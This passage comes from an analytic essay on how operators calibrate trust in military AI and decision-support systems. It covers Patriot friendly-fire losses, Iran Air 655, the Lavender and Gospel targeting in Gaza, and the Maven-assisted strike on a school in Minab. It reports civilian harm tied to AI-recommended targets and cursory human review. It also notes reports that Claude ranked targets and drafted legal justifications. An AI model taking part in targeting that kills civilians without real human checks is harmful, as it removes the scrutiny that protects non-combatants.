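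The most drastic remedy came during the war, when the Air Force responded to the second loss by barring Patriot crews from firing, even in self-defence, without its approval. Patriot killed no more friendly aircrew in that war, but it didn't launch at anything else either. The Arms Control Association reports that crews had roughly 90 seconds to detect and engage Iraq's short-range missiles, and a request for approval would use up part of that time. Hawley writes that the decision effectively took Patriot out of the fight, and that luckily no more missiles came.

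That luck matters when judging the remedy. Patriot's mistakes killed three people in 2003. It also engaged nine ballistic missiles, none of which did any harm, and a single missile in an earlier attack had killed 28 people at Dhahran. If even one of the nine would otherwise have hit a crowded building, the automatic system saved far more people than it killed. This doesn't excuse the loss of the two jets, since a version with tighter criteria and a working radio might have stopped the missiles and spared the jets. But it suggests that withholding all authority from the system could easily have been the deadlier policy if Iraq had kept firing.

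The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that the remedies after Iran Air 655 were changes to the Aegis displays and psychological testing of operators. Changing the displays seems the better idea, because a rate-of-climb indicator helps every operator on every watch. If testing screens out people who cope badly with stress, the remaining operators must still subtract one altitude reading from another during combat to tell whether an aircraft is climbing. An officer aboard Vincennes received a letter of censure, but the defence secretary ordered it withdrawn, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988).

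Ding argues that all of these remedies come too late. In his view, the military specifies its software years in advance and lets operators try it only when changing the design has become too expensive, so crews inherit faults they could have pointed out. Jaffe's missing indicator supports this view. Ding also cites the Vincennes report, which mentions the captain more than 70 times but never mentions RCA, the company that developed Aegis. This is weak evidence, because an inquiry into a ship's actions will name its captain often. Ding's example of a better method is planning software for the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, which its developers fixed within 12 hours with help from users. That case differs from air defence because nobody was trying to deceive the software and its errors could not launch a missile.

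### Why these cases give no error rate

Hawley calculates that two of Patriot's 11 engagements in 2003, or 18 per cent, hit friendly aircraft. Ding gives 25 per cent, for three friendly-fire incidents among 12 engagements, but one of those was the F-16's attack on a Patriot battery, which did not fire. The risk to a friendly crew on a given flight was much lower, at two losses in 41,000 coalition sorties, or one in 20,500. None of these figures shows how often Patriot mislabelled an aircraft, because they leave out wrong labels that crews rejected or that disappeared before anyone fired.

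Wrong "hostile" labels rarely lead to an inquiry when crews reject them. If crews received 1,000 such labels in a war and rejected 990, investigators would examine only the ten shoot-downs, and in each they would find a crew that believed a wrong label. Someone who read only their reports would think that crews always accept the system's labels, even though these crews rejected 99 per cent of the wrong ones.

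Correct shots also go unexamined. No board investigated how the crews who destroyed Iraq's nine missiles had identified them. Some of those crews may have accepted Patriot's label as quickly, and with as little checking, as the crew who destroyed the Tornado. If so, their trust was no better calibrated, and their shots were correct only because the targets were real missiles.

When a case is investigated, the findings also depend on who cooperates. The RAF inquiry had American witness statements and the Tornado's data recorder. The missile crew who shot down Malaysia Airlines flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014, killing 298 people, have never publicly described what their radar showed, so the deadliest such error on record provides almost no evidence about trust.

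Counts of lesser errors are rare, but the U.S. Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets* found at least 60 false alarms of missile attack in the 1991 Gulf War, not including the false targets that Patriot itself detected. This figure is only a numerator, and measuring calibration would have required records of how confident the crews were each time and what they did before the alarm was cancelled.

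## Target recommendations and civilian harm in air strikes

Unlike a missile crew, which can't control how many aircraft appear on its radar, the planners of an air campaign choose how many targets to attack each day. A building may stay in the same place for years, so there can be time to check it before a strike. But if software nominates thousands of buildings and commanders want to hit them within a week, the officer who approves each one may have no more time than the missile crew.

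### From a data file to an attack

A decision-support system usually does its work several steps before an aircraft takes off.

| Step | What happens | Where trust enters |
|---|---|---|
| Fusion | Software combines phone records, images and older intelligence files | Analysts trust that the data are current and concern the right person or place |
| Scoring | Software estimates how likely a person is to be a militant, or a building to be a military site | Analysts trust the estimate |
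| Nomination | Everything above a chosen score becomes a proposed target | Officers trust the cut-off |
| Approval | A commander, often with a lawyer's advice, accepts or rejects the target | The commander trusts the three earlier steps |
| Attack | An aircrew, drone or missile crew receives coordinates and a time | The crew trusts the approval |

In the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), the legal scholar Taylor Kate Woodcock describes how the output of one Israeli system passes into coordination software and then into the attack schedules of jets and drones. Information about the uncertainty in that output can be lost along the way. An analyst may see that a person scored 81 out of 100, but the pilot gets only coordinates and can't tell whether the score was 81 or 99.

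Aircrews often can't recheck a target nomination. A pilot may see children in a yard on the targeting camera and call off the attack, but can't tell from 20,000 feet whether a man in a flat belongs to a militant group, and doesn't have the files that led someone to think so. A crew that drops a satellite-guided bomb through cloud may see nothing. Aircrews have long attacked coordinates that other people gave them, but the number of targets is new.

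### How volume uses up the review

In a hypothetical example, ten officers each review target nominations for ten hours a day, a total of 6,000 minutes. Five per cent of the nominations are wrong. The officers catch 90 per cent of the wrong ones when they have five hours for each target, 60 per cent with half an hour, and 10 per cent with three minutes. For simplicity, they never reject a good target.

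| Nominations a day | Review time for each | Wrong nominations | Wrong ones approved | Share of approved targets that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 hours | 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 per cent |
| 200 | 30 minutes | 10 | 4 | 2 per cent |
| 2,000 | 3 minutes | 100 | 90 | 4.5 per cent |

With 100 times as many nominations, the officers approve 900 times as many wrong targets, although the software is as accurate as before. To give every target five hours again, the force would need to have 1,000 officers or attack fewer targets.

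### Lavender and the Gospel

The best-known claims about target recommendation systems concern Israel's war in Gaza. The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) recommends buildings as targets. The Conversation cites a report by the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 that the system generates targets "almost automatically". The Israeli army said in November 2023 that the Gospel makes recommendations to a human analyst, and that the goal was a complete match between the system's recommendation and the analyst's identification. That is a poor goal for calibrating trust, because analysts who approve every recommendation without checking it would also meet it.

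Lavender recommends people as targets. According to Woodcock, it gives everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to belong to, or be close to, a militant group, and the army can set a threshold above which a person becomes a target. Her co-author, the computer scientist Rainer Rehak, says it uses positive-unlabelled learning, in which an algorithm learns from known members of a group and a large population whose status is unknown, without any confirmed non-members. Unless the developers know roughly how many militants are in that population, a score of 80 need not mean an 80 per cent chance that someone has militant links.

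Most of what the public knows about Lavender's use comes from *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 and its Hebrew sister site, Local Call. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, all directly involved in using AI to find targets during the war, told Abraham that the system had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians. Early in the war, the army gave officers blanket permission to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the raw intelligence. One officer said he normally spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure it was a man.

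The officers also said the army knew that about 10 per cent of the markings were errors. Abraham reports that this figure came from a manual check of several hundred randomly chosen names. If the sample was 300, the true rate could plausibly be between about 7 and 13 per cent, which would mean roughly 2,500 to 5,000 people were wrongly marked. Nobody has published how many of these people the army attacked.

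The Israeli army denied the central claims when they appeared. It said that it doesn't use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, that Lavender is simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently.

The two accounts may be partly compatible, because an army can require an independent examination that hurried officers skip. But Woodcock says the military itself describes Lavender as an advanced system to track down and target militants, which is hard to reconcile with the first part of the denial. The accounts of six officers with direct experience are fairly strong evidence that the army used the system widely and with little checking. The 20-second figure is weaker evidence, since it comes from one officer describing his own habit.

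Later accounts add detail but little independent confirmation. The 2026 documentary *Naza*, in which Israeli soldiers describe the army's methods, is by Abraham and Rachel Szor. Rehak's account of the data behind Lavender draws on journalists' investigations. *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026) also appeared in +972. Counting these as separate sources would repeat the mistake of the Patriot operators who treated two linked radars as independent.

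#### Errors the army expected

If the army expected 10 per cent of the names to be wrong and approved them anyway, its trust in Lavender about matched the system's reliability on average, but it set a very low threshold for killing.

It may still have overtrusted the names near the cut-off. Say the 20,000 highest-scoring people were correct 95 per cent of the time. For the whole list of 37,000 to be 90 per cent correct, the remaining 17,000 could be only 84 per cent correct:

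$$\frac{0.90 \times 37{,}000 - 0.95 \times 20{,}000}{17{,}000} \approx 0.84$$

An officer who applied the average error rate to one of those names would assume a 10 per cent chance of error, when the rate for that group was 16 per cent. The 20-second check would catch few of these errors, because it only confirmed that the target was male, and most of the people wrongly marked were men.

Misidentification may also account for only a small part of the civilian deaths. The army often attacked marked men at home, at night, with their families present. TRT Haber's *Soykırımcı İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze'deki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale*, a hostile Turkish state broadcaster's summary of +972's reporting, says that commanders initially accepted 15 to 20 civilian deaths for a junior Hamas member and more than 100 for a senior commander. Take 100 strikes that each kill the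 marked man and five bystanders, with ten of the men wrongly marked:

$$\underbrace{90 \times 5}_{\text{right man}} + \underbrace{10 \times 6}_{\text{wrong man}} = 450 + 60 = 510 \text{ civilians}$$

Perfect identification would have prevented 60 of the 510 deaths. The other 450 resulted from a decision to accept five other deaths for each correctly identified target, and better-calibrated trust in Lavender would not have changed that decision.

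The demand for targets also seems to have come from people rather than software. According to TRT Haber, the army's chief told the cabinet 48 hours into the war that his forces had hit 1,500 targets, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why they hadn't hit 5,000. By day 35, the army had announced 15,000, twice as many as in 51 days of fighting in 2014 and almost three times the daily rate. Ben Daniel argues that AI made mass bombing look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. If he is right, deference to the machine was useful to commanders, so they would have had little reason to discourage it.

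### Maven and the school in Minab

The American counterpart is the Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir. It combines satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals, and it also classifies targets and recommends weapons, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026). The Pentagon raised the contract's limit to about $1.3 billion in May 2025. Because Maven leaves the attack to people, it largely falls outside the senior review that Directive 3000.09 requires for some autonomous weapons.

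On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit a primary school and its grounds in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times, *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). KEYT reports that Iranian state media gave a higher toll of 168 children and 14 adults.

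The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility for the school strike in Iran. In October, advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth planned to withhold the US investigators' report until after the November elections, although it had been nearly finished for months, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The public account of the cause therefore depends mostly on unnamed officials.

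They blame an outdated entry in the main military intelligence database, which still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility. The school stood on land that had once been part of a Guard naval compound. An American analyst noticed changes to the site as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the database. The correct information existed, but the people deciding to fire did not see it, as happened with the Iranian airliner's altitude aboard the Vincennes. Maven received the mislabeled entry and included the site in its recommended targets for the first day.

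The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* relays a New York Times finding that planners used satellite images about seven years old, which did not show the school. Images from around 2019 should have shown it, because a commercial image from 2018 already shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch. Either the planners' images were older than reported and nobody had updated them, or they showed signs of the school that nobody recognised.

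#### Trusting Maven, or ignoring a warning

The officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. If Maven could not flag such problems, those staff overtrusted it by treating the absence of a warning as a sign that the intelligence had been checked.

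Three people gave CNN a different account, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). They said the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials bypassed them for "expediency". If their account is accurate, the officials failed to comply with correct alerts.

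Both accounts could be true if the alerts were in a different program or if the people who bypassed them weren't the ones who later relied on Maven. Training in what Maven does and doesn't check would address the first problem but do little about the second, where officials went ahead despite a warning.

#### What is established about AI's part

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said AI helped his staff process large amounts of information while humans made the final decisions on what to attack and when, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*. Officials told Bloomberg that Maven cut much of the work on target lists from hours to minutes. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. AI therefore had a part in the process that put the Minab school on the target list.

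The school was wrongly labelled in a database that people maintained, and no public evidence shows that an AI model picked it by itself or mistook it for a barracks. Military Times reports that Maven identifies objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, but that figure is for recognising objects in images, so it doesn't cover errors in the database. Former military officials quoted in the same report blame humans.

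Reports also differ on the role of Claude, Anthropic's language model, which the Pentagon used with Maven. Military Times describes it as ranking targets by importance and drafting legal justifications. The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude doesn't directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. Neither describes what, if anything, Claude did with the Minab entry.

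The case that AI played a role is even weaker for the strike on a sports centre in Lamerd that day. UN investigators attribute the strike to the United States, but Central Command denies having attacked the city, and no published account links an AI system to the strike.

### What the law requires before an attack

The main treaty rule is Article 57 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. It requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. They must take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, and must not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Anyone able to cancel the attack must do so once it becomes apparent that the target is civilian. Under Article 52, attackers must presume that a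 school is not being used for military purposes if there is doubt. Neither the United States nor Israel has ratified the protocol, but both accept the duty to take feasible precautions as customary law.

"Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones, so a crew under attack is expected to check less than a planner who has a week. A side that set the pace itself has a much weaker claim that it lacked time. Officials told Bloomberg that the aim on 28 February was to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, which is a real military reason to strike many targets at once. That reason applies best to missile launchers, which can move or fire. A fixed building that analysts had listed for years could have been reviewed long before the war.

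The Intercept (2026) quotes Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on targeting, as calling the strike a failure in "fundamental targeting doctrine and standards". He considers the first images and intelligence on a target to be only the start of the work. More checking was possible in Minab on the day of the strike. Amnesty International (2026) spoke to a resident who said school staff began telling parents at about 10 a.m. to collect their children, and the provincial governor said the strike happened at 10.45. A drone watching the site might have seen families arriving, but it isn't publicly known whether one was available.

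A UN fact-finding mission concluded in September that the strike was a war crime. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports the mission's view that American forces knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and acted recklessly. The mission also said the forces had relied on intelligence that a senior commander was at the site, which Bloomberg's account of an outdated facility entry does not mention.

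Recklessness would be harder to prove against an officer who sincerely believed that Maven had screened out old files, and so may not have been aware of the risk, than against one who dismissed an alert about old files and had clearly been told of it. Overtrust is not a full defence, however, because the duty to verify still applies to people who think a machine has done it for them. Sarah Yager of Human Rights Watch (2026) similarly said that the findings "cannot be boiled down to a blameless mistake".

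### Can these tools spare civilians?

Target recommendations can reduce civilian harm if they find errors that people miss. Neustein (2026), in *On the AI-Driven Targeting System in Gaza*, defends Lavender as a necessity. According to Lebanon24's *من يختار الأهداف في غزة؟*, she argues that Israel had more than 240 hostages to recover and allies pressing it to finish quickly. In her account, matching phone records, surveillance and facial recognition by hand would have taken too long and might have pushed the army towards less precise attacks. Human analysts also make mistakes and have prejudices.

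The last point is true, and an argument against AI that ignores human error is weak. The argument about a shortage of time is less convincing. If 100 analysts worked ten hours a day, they could spend an hour on each of Lavender's 37,000 names in 37 days. Spending ten hours on each would take about a year, so Neustein's argument depends on how much work a proper check requires. Either way, the army could have spent much longer than 20 seconds on each name, even if it spent less than an hour.

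Minab is a better example of what such tools could do, because software that connected the analyst's 2019 note to the database entry might have saved the school. Since the strike, Palantir has added a function to Maven that reviews intelligence again and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it has already caught some anomalies. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* reports that Central Command has tightened its procedures and expanded AI checks.

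Staff who already expected Maven to catch old files may now stop looking for them. This may matter less than what planners do with the time they save. To illustrate, suppose that 20 out of 1,000 targets have outdated files, and that people alone find 10 of these while the new function finds 16.

| Who checks | Targets | Outdated files that remain |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 1,000 | 10 |
| Software, then people | 1,000 | 2 |
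| Software alone | 1,000 | 4 |
| Software alone | 3,000 | 12 |

Even complacent staff would do better with the tool than without it, as long as the number of targets stays the same. If they use the time saved to attack three times as many targets, more civilians are at risk than before the software improved. The Pentagon has also cut the staff who would do the second check. Bloomberg's sources said that Hegseth reduced its civilian-harm teams by about 90 per cent and Central Command's team from ten people to one. No one from these teams reviewed the Minab site, though it's unclear whether they would have spotted the school.

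### Approving a wingman's target list

A fighter pilot could face the same problem if the software on an accompanying CCA proposed targets for the pilot to approve. Enemark argues that this approval may not amount to control unless the pilot has time to check whether the AI has labelled each target correctly and how much damage the weapon would do.

He adds that too much data from the drones can tempt pilots to rely on the machine instead of thinking for themselves. He also compares the pilots to the Patriot crews, who he thinks probably felt forced to trust their system. But a Patriot crew believed that a missile was about to hit it. A pilot choosing ground targets from a drone's list can usually decline all of them and lose only an opportunity to strike, so the comparison applies mainly when the pilot is under fire.

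There is a harder problem for the pilot who judges the software correctly. If five drones each propose four targets and the pilot has 90 seconds, each target gets 4.5 seconds. If the software is right 95 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, the chance that all 20 targets are correct is:

$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

A well-calibrated pilot who approves every target on the list knows that it probably contains at least one mistake, while a pilot who thinks the software never errs doesn't know this. Better calibration therefore makes the pilot more blameworthy for approving the whole list, unless it also leads the pilot to approve fewer targets.

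Pilots already attack targets chosen by human staff without checking them, and few people think this makes the pilots irresponsible. But the staff had time to look at the evidence, and an inquiry can question them afterwards. If a drone proposes a target seconds before the attack, the pilot may be the only person who has seen it. Commanders could restore some of that scrutiny by limiting drones to targets that staff had reviewed before take-off, although this would give up much of the benefit of having drones search for new ones.

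### What it would take to blame misplaced trust

To attribute civilian deaths to miscalibrated trust, an investigator would have to rule out bad data, haste and a policy of accepting such deaths. Besides strike records, the investigator would need every target nomination, including the rejected ones, with its score, the age of its data, the time each reviewer spent on it and the files they opened. Reviewers would also have to record, before learning the outcome, how reliable they thought each recommendation was.

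Someone who doesn't know the software's label would then have to establish what each target was, which may be impossible for much of the war in Gaza. According to TRT Haber, +972 found that the army had examined only about 150 cases by August 2026, and that it recorded every marked person it killed as a terrorist, so wrong markings counted as successes in the statistics.

With good records, an air force could separate the causes by having new teams review old nominations. Here is how the results might look for 50 nominations that were wrong:

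| Team | Time for each | Sees the software's recommendation? | Wrong targets approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original officers | 3 minutes | Yes | 40 |
| Second team | 3 minutes | No | 35 |
| Third team | 3 hours | No | 10 |

In this example, seeing the recommendation accounts for five wrong approvals and haste for 25. The other ten come from misleading files that even careful reviewers approved. The teams would also have to review correct nominations, because a team that rejected everything would make no wrong approvals. The investigator would still need the reviewers' own estimates to tell how many of the five approvals linked to the recommendation came from overtrust and how many from overload.

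The Pentagon could run this test on its target list for 28 February. The second and third teams would need exactly the files the original reviewers could open, leaving out the analyst's 2019 note if those reviewers had no access to it. If the third team also approved the school as a target, the main fault would lie in the intelligence files, and more caution towards Maven's recommendations would probably not have saved the children.
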